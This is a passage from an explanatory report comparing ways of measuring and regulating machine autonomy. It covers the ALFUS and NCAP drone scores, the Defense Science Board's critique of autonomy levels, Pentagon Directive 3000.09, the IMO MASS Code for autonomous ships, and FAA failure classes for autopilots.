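Other organisations mostly adopted the ALFUS vocabulary. The second edition of the terminology volume, NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), lists three standards from the standards body ASTM International that had adopted or cited its terms to a significant extent. The standards cover search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and unmanned undersea vehicles.

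The framework's first intended user was Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation programme with the largest group of robots that the Defense Department then expected to become more autonomous. *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (Huang, 2004) reports that in October 2004 the programme's lead contractor presented a tool for calculating the scores. But the contractor's own five autonomy levels (remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous) all concerned human independence, so the programme still had a single scale for autonomy. By the end of 2007 the ALFUS group had put off updating the tool until its members agreed on the metrics.

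In search and rescue, a Department of Homeland Security programme drew on the terminology for its performance measures. NIST was also building test arenas with adjustable levels of difficulty. Evaluators can build the rubble and see whether the robot gets through, which avoids many of the problems with scoring an environment. Success in one arena is still limited evidence of how a robot would cope with a real collapsed building.

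### NCAP: rating a machine before it has a mission

An ALFUS score depends on a particular mission and environment, which is awkward for a buyer who doesn't yet know where a robot will go. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, proposed testing a ground vehicle's components without considering any mission, and called the result the vehicle's non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP). Durst and Gray (2013) extended the method to other unmanned systems.

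NCAP has two parts. One is a level from 0 to 3, which depends on how far the machine gets through a sequence of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. The other is a score for the performance of the machine's components. Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021) applied both to seven small drones, labelled A to G, in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

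| NCAP level | What the machine can do | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Senses its surroundings but builds no model of them | C, F, G |
| 1 | Builds a model, such as a map | B |
| 2 | Uses the model to make plans | None |
| 3 | Carries out its plans without help | A, D, E |

Level 3 is supposed to mean that a drone needs no human input during its mission. Hertel and colleagues assigned the level based on features such as obstacle avoidance, automatic landing and target tracking, but a drone could have all of these and still need a person to decide what to do when it finds something unexpected.

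For the component score, they used ten features, including flight time, weight, camera resolution and the number of preprogrammed behaviours. They tried five ways of combining these features. Drone E came first every time, but the other rankings changed:

- With equal weights, drone B came last when the researchers divided each value by the highest in its category. It came second when they measured how far each value lay from the average, in standard deviations.
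- Drone F beat drone D under all five methods when the weights were equal. Drone D beat drone F under all five when sensors and preprogrammed behaviours carried 45% of the weight.

So the reversal with the imaginary robots also happens with real drones. Many of the ten features have little to do with autonomy. Drone F, for example, is fast and has a high-resolution camera, but it is at Level 0. Hertel and colleagues criticise the original method for adding the level and the component score together, because the two measure very different things. They plot them as two coordinates instead.

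Leaving out the environment also means that a washing machine which weighs the laundry, chooses a programme and runs it could arguably reach Level 3. Hertel and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing small drones only with one another.

A low-context score can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but predicting whether a machine will succeed requires knowing its mission. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* calculates a drone's expected performance on a target-tracking mission and compares the prediction with field tests.

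### Why the vocabulary spread further than the scoring

Scoring a robot with ALFUS takes much more work than adopting a definition, and the instructions are incomplete. The 2007 framework lists the scale for the ratio of possible to successful moves as "to be defined". Roboticlab.eu's course page *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining test results rather than a test in itself. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the framework and get different scores because they chose different tests.

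Some of the metrics are also hard to observe from outside. An observer can count how often an operator intervenes, but may need the machine's software records to find out how much of a plan the machine produced. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) treats this as a general problem. Designers can specify a level of autonomy, but observers in the field cannot measure it, and the machine may behave more or less autonomously than its designers intended.

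Scores can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) argues that some autonomy measures are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, a team could raise its robot's score for human independence by telling operators to intervene less, which would make the robot look more autonomous but might make it crash more often.

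The most persistent obstacle to measuring autonomy on several axes is probably that managers and commanders want one number. Clough's team replaced a three-axis chart, which its managers liked, with a scale from 0 to 10. The ALFUS group wanted a similar scale from its first meeting, even though its members already thought that autonomy had several dimensions. A properly reported ALFUS result is a profile with a list of assumptions about the mission, the terrain and the weights, which is much harder to put in a budget request than a single number.

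*Quantifying Turing* revises contextual autonomous capability and defines three independent metrics, which would solve the problem of overlapping axes if they really are independent. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone company Exyn Technologies, include environmental complexity in another set of levels for aircraft. They acknowledge that people have been debating such definitions since about 2002 and that each new one adds "more straw to the pile". The Defense Science Board concluded in 2012 that the Pentagon should stop using levels altogether.

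## The US Defense Science Board's case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and thought the debate over levels was getting in the way. In 2012 its task force found that drones made too little use of proven software for taking off, landing, planning routes and returning to base after losing contact. Meanwhile the services, and even groups within a single service, were spending time and money on competing definitions of autonomy.

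### What the Board thought levels get wrong

The Defense Science Board traced most of the military schemes to Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-step scale for undersea robots. Engineers could use Sheridan's levels to describe how a person and a computer were sharing the work at a given moment. The services turned the levels into a development plan, with each one a milestone on the way to the next.

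One result was that designers concentrated on the computer and neglected how it would work with an operator. A manager whose next milestone is "Level 4" has more reason to pay for the software that Level 4 requires than for a screen that shows the operator what the drone is about to do. The Board called the resulting designs "brittle", meaning that they work in the conditions engineers expected, but the military has to add staff to handle other conditions.

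Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps. The Board instead described a continuum, from a person making every decision to one only supervising from a distance. This improves little on levels, because a continuum is still a single scale with finer divisions. The Board's better argument was that a machine performs several functions at once and may need different amounts of help with each, so it can be at more than one level at the same time.

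A vehicle also does not stay at one level for a whole mission. Take-off, searching and landing may each need a different division of functions between human and machine, and an unexpected event can change that division partway through.

The Board also worried that the term "fully autonomous" at the top of the scale could suggest a machine that nobody controls, making commanders reluctant to use even modest automation. It said that fully autonomous systems do not exist, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

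### Three views of a design

The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework in which designers state which functions they assign to people and which to computers, and then examine the design from three views.

- The "cognitive echelon" view covers who makes which decisions at each rank of command. A pilot or sensor operator controls the vehicle and its sensors and watches for faults. A team leader plans the mission and coordinates vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies.
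- The timeline view covers how the allocation changes as a mission begins, proceeds and ends. Most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle part, such as flying between planned points.
- The "trade space" view covers what the designer gives up in return for each improvement, under five headings.

The first view includes software that a scale for vehicles would miss, such as programs that assign aircraft to targets. Commanders were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although computers are well suited to that job. The task force's two leaders, Murphy and Shields (2012), add in their slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, that moving any function from a person to a computer affects performance, cost and the number of people needed.

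### The framework applied to one reconnaissance flight

Suppose soldiers send a small drone to look for lorries along a road. In 2012 such drones often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the raw video. The Board thought existing software would let one part-time operator look after several drones. A design for this flight might divide the work as follows.

| Phase | Drone operator | Team leader | Mission commander |
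|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Computer plots a path to suit the camera and terrain, and takes off once the operator agrees | Person chooses the stretch of road and sets limits on changes to the plan | Person decides that the road is worth searching |
| Search | Computer flies and picks out possible lorries; person checks them | Computer proposes a new route if the wind rises; person approves it | Computer combines the sightings with other reports; person decides what they mean |
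| End | Computer flies home and lands, even without a radio link | Person decides whether to send another drone | Computer sorts the images; person decides what to do next |

During the search, this drone is at three steps of the ten-step scale. It flies by itself and reports its position (step 7), narrows hours of video to a few possible lorries (step 3), and changes its route if the team leader approves (step 5). A buyer who asked for "a step 5 drone" would have specified only how it changes its route.

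The table does not show what the design costs. For that, the designers would go through the five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | A possible choice | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | A path that covers the most road on one battery | Strong wind leaves part of the road unsearched |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Search only the road | The lorries have moved under some trees, and the drone keeps searching an empty road |
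| Central or distributed control | Each drone chooses its own stretch | Two drones search the same stretch, or staff spend their time preventing it |
| Local or global view | A narrow, detailed picture | The operator identifies one lorry and misses the convoy behind it |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Turn back whenever the radio link fails | The drone survives but leaves the soldiers without a lookout |

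The Board had seen similar problems with the Predator, a much larger drone. The extra data it collected required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Automating take-off and landing could have cut operating costs by 30%. Planners had expected drones to fly 20 continuous patrols, but demand rose to 85. A single patrol often needed 170 support staff, and at that rate 85 patrols would require more than 14,000 people.

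### How well the argument holds up

The Predator figures are good evidence that more capability can require more people, but weaker evidence against levels. The Board linked the 170 people to demand that exceeded what the system was designed for, which could have happened without a scale of autonomy levels. To show that levels produce worse designs, someone would need to compare programmes that used them with similar programmes that did not.

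Some objections also apply only to certain schemes. For example, the objection to discrete steps applies to a single scale but hardly to ALFUS, which averages scores and can therefore produce values such as 7.8.

The Board's objection to assigning one level per mission applies partly to ALFUS. ALFUS scores subtasks separately, which is close to what the Board wanted, but it also combines those scores into one figure for each axis. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell which subtasks were automatic, such as a landing, and which needed constant help, such as a search.

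The objection about collaboration applies most strongly to ALFUS, because its human independence score rises as people do less. An operator and a drone that often exchange tasks and find every lorry could score lower on that axis than a drone that flies alone and misses half of them. ALFUS does count the operator's workload, but a light workload doesn't show that the operator and drone work well together.

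The three objections mostly don't apply to metro grades. A metro line can run at one grade all day, and the grade specifies what staff must do. The Board was writing about military vehicles, whose missions and surroundings change far more than a metro line's.

The Board's proposed framework gives no total score, so a buyer can't use it to rank two drones, and a designer still has to judge how much resilience is worth giving up for a longer search. Murphy and Shields called for new ways to quantify these trade-offs. The Board's list of the five trade-offs also appears to swap the explanations of "impact" and "perspectives", which are the other way round in its table and later discussion.

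### Why buyers and lawmakers still want a label

Contracts and laws need terms that people can use without reading a full function allocation for every machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes this argument about weapons, saying that if officials, companies and congressional committees mean different things by "autonomous", they cannot properly debate what to permit, and governments will struggle to agree on common rules.

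Lawmakers already rely on such labels. In June 2026, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. Under the Board's framework, the senator would have had to ask about particular functions, ranks and phases of a mission. Such questions might have produced better answers, but only from somebody who already knew how the weapons worked.

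The reply is persuasive, but it does not justify levels as a design method, which was the Board's main target. Levels can serve as short labels for deciding which machines get closer scrutiny, while engineers use a full function allocation to build them.

### The 2016 study

The Board's 2012 framework does not seem to have become standard in the Pentagon. The executive summary of the Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) makes many recommendations but proposes neither that framework nor levels. The Board's definition of autonomy lasted longer, and a Pentagon roadmap quoted it in 2015.

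The 2016 study also defined autonomy more narrowly. In 2012 the Board had defined it as any capability that people delegate to a machine, but it now excluded systems that follow fixed rules without deviation and required an autonomous system to compose and choose between courses of action. A drone that always flies straight home when it loses contact would meet only the 2012 definition.

The study grouped the underlying technologies under the headings "sense", "think/decide", "act" and "team". The first three roughly cover the four stages of a control action. "Team" covers work with people and other machines, so the simpler scheme still reflects the Board's earlier concern with collaboration.

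Trust had become the central issue. The Board wanted people to be able to tell whether a system in use had exceeded its competence, and to act if it had. They could not judge this from a level assigned at the design stage. The study also found that most of the Pentagon's robots and unmanned vehicles were still remotely operated.

### Directive 3000.09: three categories for weapons

In November 2012, four months after the Board advised against levels, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by the operator's role. According to FAS, the directive was meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Just Security describes the three categories and gives examples, including one drone that fits two of them.

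| Category | Who selects the targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a specific group of targets | Anduril's Altius drone, as operators reportedly use it, with a person making the final decision to attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects them while an operator watches and can intervene | The Altius as Anduril has marketed it |
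| Autonomous | The weapon selects and attacks them without further intervention | Arguably the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that attacks radars |

These categories resemble levels but apply only to selecting and attacking targets. A drone could take off, navigate and land by itself and still be classed as semi-autonomous. The directive therefore avoids giving one grade to everything a vehicle does.

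It does not avoid the problem of changes during a mission. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, so a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch might have become autonomous on the way.

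The category determines how much review a weapon needs. According to Lawfare, the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon but requires additional formal review before the Pentagon develops certain systems with more autonomy. But a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. The Board had feared this kind of reaction to the word "autonomous".

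Weapons in every category must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The United States has deliberately given this phrase no fixed definition, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available. This requirement is closer to the Board's approach than the three categories are.

In January 2023, the Pentagon made the first major update to the directive since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reported that the core of the policy stayed the same.

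A larger change to the directive may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

One question for the update is how to treat AI that plans operations and proposes them to commanders. According to Just Security, such AI has no clear place in the directive, which classifies weapons. In the Board's framework, this planning falls under the functions of a mission commander.

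The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these machines. It plans to combine the services' scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One of the first tasks, due by 4 December 2026, was to give the services directions on careers in robotics.

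## Ships since 2026: approving functions and operating limits instead of a degree

The MASS Code, which IMO (2026) adopted in May, gives cargo ships a list of functions, with the person or system responsible for each one in each part of a voyage. This is roughly what the Defense Science Board had wanted for military vehicles. The Code's chapters, certificate forms and annexes contain none of the four degrees of autonomy from 2018. The closest wording is its definition of an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", but no rule depends on the degree.

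A ship comes under the Code only if it has autonomous or remotely operated functions and the government whose flag it flies considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for them. An ordinary autopilot would not normally qualify, since SOLAS already has rules for autopilots. The Code is voluntary for now, so its requirements are recommendations, though a government can make them conditions of its approval.

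### Limits for the ship and limits for each system

To get a ship approved, the applicant first writes a concept of operations. It describes what the ship will do, which functions will be autonomous or remotely operated, where the people will be and what will happen when something goes wrong.

Its central part is the ship's operational envelope (OE), which covers the area of operation, radio coverage, traffic, weather and the division of tasks between people and systems. IMO gives the example of a limit on how many other ships may be within six nautical miles.

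Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which that system works as intended. A camera's ODD might exclude fog, even if the ship may still sail in fog by radar. IMO wants every such system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. Otherwise, people might keep relying on it after it has become unreliable.

Together, the two sets of limits produce four situations.

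| Situation | What has happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Every system is within its ODD and the ship is within its OE | The voyage continues |
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship as a whole is still within its OE | The voyage continues, perhaps more slowly or with people doing more |
| Fallback state | The ship can no longer stay within its OE | The ship enters a predefined safe condition until it can return to its OE |
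| Contingency plan | The ship has gone beyond its fallback states | People and systems follow an emergency plan |

A ship that leaves its OE without reaching a fallback state is in an "unsafe state", which the whole arrangement exists to prevent.

The degraded state is the most useful of these ideas. Without it, a ship with dozens of systems would have to interrupt its voyage whenever one of them left its ODD, and stopping at sea can be dangerous.

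Designers choose the fallback states, which might include slowing down, holding position or anchoring. They must define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each state, and be able to test it. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. A ship that can only anchor, for example, has no fallback state in water too deep for its anchor.

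The Code's terms for operating states are not entirely consistent. It defines a degraded state as a deviation from normal operation, but it also defines normal operation as anything within the OE, which includes degraded states. A chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for running at reduced performance, which elsewhere would be a degraded state. IMO will need to resolve this before the Code becomes binding, because a ship must alert its operators when it enters a fallback state, and a surveyor has to know which events require an alert.

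### A cargo ship loses a sensor, then its data link

Suppose a cargo ship is crossing open water at night with nobody on board. Software steers it and avoids collisions while an operator watches from shore. The software is within its ODD only when both radar and thermal cameras are working. If the cameras fail, the concept of operations allows the operator to avoid collisions by radar alone, at reduced speed. The ship's OE requires either working software or an operator who can take over.

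| Event | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Normal operation | Software avoids other ships and the operator watches |
| The thermal cameras fail | Degraded state | The system alerts the operator, who takes over collision avoidance and slows the ship |
| The main data link fails | Still a degraded state | A backup link takes over, since a single failure should not reduce capacity |
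| The backup link fails too | Fallback state | The ship holds its position and warns nearby ships by radio |
| The engine stops and the ship drifts | Contingency plan | Staff on shore alert the coastguard and send a tug |

The order of the failures matters because the collision-avoidance software would have remained within its ODD if the links had failed while the cameras still worked. IMO requires a ship that loses its link to enter a fallback state only "when necessary", so the concept of operations might let this ship carry on alone for a few minutes in empty water.

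The example also shows what can go wrong with a fallback state. A ship holding its position still has to detect approaching traffic, and this one has lost half its means of detecting it. Its designers would need a fallback state that is safe with radar alone. The ship should also notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it can't without a link. The staff on shore would have to work out what happened from their own display, which must show whether the link is working.

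Under the 2018 scheme, this ship would have started at Degree 4, moved to Degree 3 when the operator took over, and returned to Degree 4, the highest degree, when the links failed and it was least able to cope.

### What a mode of operation records

The Code uses "mode of operation" for the way in which people and systems are running the ship's functions at a given time. A ship may change mode between phases of a voyage, and the concept of operations must set out the criteria and procedure for each change. For each mode, it must also identify:

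- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- which people or software perform them
- who or what supervises them
- whether those people and that software are on board or elsewhere
- which other systems and staff take part

The record that comes with the ship's certificate has a table for this. Part of the table for the imaginary cargo ship might read as follows.

| Voyage phase and function | Who performs it, and where | Who supervises it, and where |
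|---|---|---|
| Harbour: steering | Remote operator, on shore | Master, on shore |
| Open water: steering | Software, on board | Remote operator, on shore |
| Open water: collision avoidance | Software, on board | Remote operator, on shore |
| Open water with failed cameras: collision avoidance | Remote operator, on shore | Master, on shore |
| Whole voyage: watching the engine | Software, on board | Engineer, on shore |

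Unlike the 2018 degrees, this table treats where people are and who decides separately, and it has a column for supervision. The Code allows either a person or a program to supervise a function.

Navigation alone can have four entries: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. If a shipowner automates only route following, the only navigation requirements in the Code that the ship has to meet are the general ones and those for following a route.

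A project announced in June 2026 would fit this approach well. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that the classification society ABS, two Korean shipping and shipbuilding companies and the navigation firm Avikus are studying a very large ore carrier whose crew could leave the bridge empty in low-risk conditions, such as open ocean. Under the Code, the empty bridge would be one mode of operation in one phase of the voyage, whereas under the four degrees the ship might have been Degree 1 for the whole voyage, because its crew would be on board and ready to take control throughout.

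### Five steps to approval

A list of functions and limits is only as good as the evidence behind it. The approval process has five steps, some of which may overlap:

1. In preliminary design development, the applicant submits the concept of operations, early design documents and a high-level risk assessment.
2. For preliminary design approval, the applicant carries out a full risk assessment of every function that autonomous or remote operation affects. The applicant also summarises which tasks people and systems perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, lists any departures from existing rules and proposes a test plan.
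3. During testing, the applicant may use simulations first, but they cannot replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate can allow the ship to operate in a particular area for a limited time while the tests continue.
4. For final approval, the applicant shows that the ship meets the agreed criteria. After a survey, the government or an organisation that it recognises issues the certificate.
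5. In operation, surveyors inspect the ship every year. If the concept of operations changes, the applicant repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

The amount of detail depends on how complex, novel and risky the ship is. The number of independent safeguards should also increase with the risk. This is closer to the approach for aircraft autopilots than to a scale of autonomy, although the Code does not rank failures by severity.

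The standard throughout is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The Code does not quantify this, and each applicant agrees the criteria with a government, so two governments could approve quite different limits for identical ships. Governments also have a lot of discretion in interpreting terms such as "sufficient" and "adequate", and the requirement that software be "transparent and explainable", which would be difficult to apply strictly to a neural network that recognises ships.

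### The remote operations centre

IMO's 2021 review of the treaties found no requirements for a remote control centre. The Code now has a chapter on these centres, which it calls remote operations centres. A centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and a failure at the centre must not put a ship in an unsafe state.

Only one location may control the ship at a time, and displays in the centre and on the ship must both show which location has control. If intruders compromise the centre, a separate mechanism should cut it off. The ship then enters a fallback state until another location, possibly the ship itself, can take control.

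A centre may operate several ships, but approval for one does not automatically extend to the next. For example, IMO says that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original assumptions. When an emergency alarm sounds on one ship, dedicated operators, including that ship's master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A centre with several ships therefore needs spare operators, as in the Oslofjord demonstration.

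The Code partly answers the old question of whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those the STCW convention requires of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. But each government may decide whether to treat the centre as an extension of the bridge or engine room, which would bring its staff under the convention's watchkeeping rules. The committee kept this option even though one delegation argued during the final negotiations that nobody had enough experience of these centres to make that decision, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

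### A human master in every mode

Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever its mode of operation. The master may be on shore, and several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The meeting in June 2023 had allowed one master to be responsible for several ships at once in certain circumstances, but the Code's manning rules do not settle whether this is permitted.

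The Code requires the master to be on board whenever anybody else is, so the Norwegian operators could move a captain ashore only once everyone else had left the ship too. On a literal reading, the rule would also apply to people an uncrewed ship had rescued from the sea, and no master could join them in time. IMO probably did not intend this, because its chapter on rescue says that such people should be able to communicate with a remote operations centre.

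The crew and remote operators responsible for a ship must be able to understand what its systems report, supervise them, check their decisions where appropriate and intervene. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. Controls that override the navigation system must be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately.

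People also need "ample time" and enough information to understand a situation before they assume responsibility. An override switch may work at once, but the person pressing it may still be finding out where the other ships are. Warnings therefore have to come early, and the Code calls for an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD. It sets no minimum warning time. A ship that takes several minutes to stop would presumably need much more warning than a small ferry.

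### Whether this leaves room for full autonomy

Under the Code, a ship with nobody on board could sail from port to port with software performing every navigation function, but someone would have to supervise it. Even if software plans the voyage, the master has to approve the plan before the ship uses it. Degree 4 covered ships with nobody on board whether or not anyone supervised them.

IMO's reason for the requirement is that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations". It is less clear how much attention "always prepared" demands. A remote operator might watch one ship continuously, or look after ten and wait for an alarm. Under the Code, watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive, which counts against the second arrangement but does not rule it out.

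The requirement is hardest to meet when the data link fails. No radio link is perfectly reliable, so the operators of an uncrewed ship will not always be able to take over. When the imaginary cargo ship lost both links, it had to operate without human control, and with a broken sensor, until one of them returned. The Code therefore depends on full autonomy for short periods, which may be the most difficult of the voyage. An applicant would have to show that the fallback state is safe without human help.

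People in the industry broadly accept that supervision will continue. Michael Kei, a vice president at ABS, sees attention shifting from fully unmanned ships to "supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations" (Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*). The trade publication gCaptain (2026) warns against treating the Code as permission for fleets of unmanned ships to cross the oceans, but considers it important that IMO now recognises these ships as a category that needs its own rules.

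### Voluntary rules until 2032

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and other government ships in non-commercial service.

The Code also excludes passenger ships, including Japan's autonomous ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*. It covers cargo ships that fall under a part of SOLAS that generally applies only to international voyages. The three Norwegian and three Japanese cargo ships already in commercial service sail domestic routes, so the Code does not formally cover them, though their governments can use it as a model. Some of the most experienced operators may therefore contribute to the mandatory Code without having needed to follow the voluntary version.

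SOLAS remains binding. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement by following the Code instead, the government must record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's certificates.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 14–18 December 2026 | IMO's safety committee meets to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory Code and a new SOLAS chapter |
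| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the later dates, and its *Circular Letter No.5240* (2026) gives the dates of the December session. In the experience-building phase, governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. Governments have been able to use the Code since July, but there is no agreed form for reporting on it because the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework in May. The December session is also due to draw up a reporting template and decide what to ask of IMO's specialist sub-committees.

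Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory Code enter into force in 2036 instead of 2032. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, on the understanding that IMO might revise it. Some delegations warned against putting the 2030 target ahead of the quality of the rules.

### National responses and criticism

Countries with autonomous ships mostly want to shape how IMO collects the evidence. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories, and South Korea proposed a three-stage programme modelled on the one for ballast water. Russia reported on its own use of autonomous ships. One Sea, an industry group, asked for strict deadlines and for reports that identify rules holding back new technology.

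Other countries worry more about the effects on people and on states with fewer resources. The Cook Islands said the draft paid too little attention to the human element, and asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers from developing countries. Several delegations noted that developing countries may lack the technical experts to oversee such ships. Such a shortage would matter more under the Code than under a simple scale, because a government has to assess every concept of operations on its merits.

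IMO also postponed some technical questions. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, but the committee left these for the experience-building phase. Another view was that the Code includes too little on who oversees communications networks, and that IMO should consider an arrangement like the one for ships' distress radio system. This is one of the more serious gaps because losing a link can put an uncrewed ship into a fallback state.

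One state wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy", which would make owners pay for damage even when they were not at fault. It also reserved the right to control which autonomous ships enter its waters. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. A country that wanted a strict liability law for highly autonomous ships would now have to define those ships by their functions or modes of operation, because the Code has no levels of autonomy.

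## Aircraft autopilots: authority set by the consequences of failure

Regulators don't give an airliner's autopilot an autonomy grade, although it can follow a route across an ocean, descend, land and steer along the runway centreline. Engineers automated flying one function at a time, and for each one, regulators asked what would happen to the aircraft if it failed. Early autopilots held a heading and an altitude, later ones followed a radio beam towards the runway, and autothrust took over engine power. US technical standards for autopilots date from 1947, according to the FAA (2014), three decades before Sheridan and Verplank published their ten-step scale.

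American regulators have ranked aircraft functions by how much the aircraft depends on them. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) called a function "critical" if its failure would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The two lower ranks were "essential" and "non-essential". A simple device could therefore rank above an elaborate one.

### Five classes of failure

The current US rule, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), covers most of an airliner's equipment, and parts of it apply even to coffee makers. Europe's counterpart is EASA's CS 25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote the US rule and brought it closer to the European one.

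A manufacturer lists the possible failure conditions, then classifies each by severity, considering the phase of flight and the weather. The class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the examples are illustrative.

| Class | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | A passenger's screen goes blank |
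| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | The autopilot disconnects in calm cruise |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | The autopilot rolls the aircraft sharply, and the pilots recover |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | The autopilot starts a dive that throws passengers against the ceiling |
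| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | The autopilot pitches the nose down just before touchdown |

The same fault can belong to different classes depending on when it occurs. An autopilot that disconnects at 35,000 feet gives the pilots a little more to do, but one that disconnects at 30 feet in thick fog may leave them no time to land safely by hand. An autopilot therefore has no single class, much as a ship with automatic steering and manual mooring has no single degree of autonomy.

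A single failure must also not cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement with redundancy. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But two computers that share a power supply could fail together, and the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

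Hidden failures also undermine redundancy, because a backup that has already failed unnoticed offers no protection. When a manufacturer can't eliminate a dangerous hidden failure, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Where "one in a billion" comes from

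British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, while they were certifying Concorde:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions.
4. They divided the allowance equally, which gave each condition one per billion hours.

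The hundred was an assumption, made because adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. The limit is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. A single condition at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring, but a hundred such conditions would cause about six accidents.

The FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe in service, which is a better reason than the original derivation. A favourable calculation is not enough for approval if experience shows the failure can happen.

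### Software: evidence in place of a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, so a failure rate describes it poorly. A programming error is present from the first flight but causes a failure only when particular circumstances trigger it. Engineers can't test every state of a complex system, and a billion hours of testing would take one computer about 114,000 years.

Regulators therefore ask how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* says consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence required. According to Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, the assurance level depends on the worst credible failure the software could contribute to. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level.

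| Assurance level | Worst failure condition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
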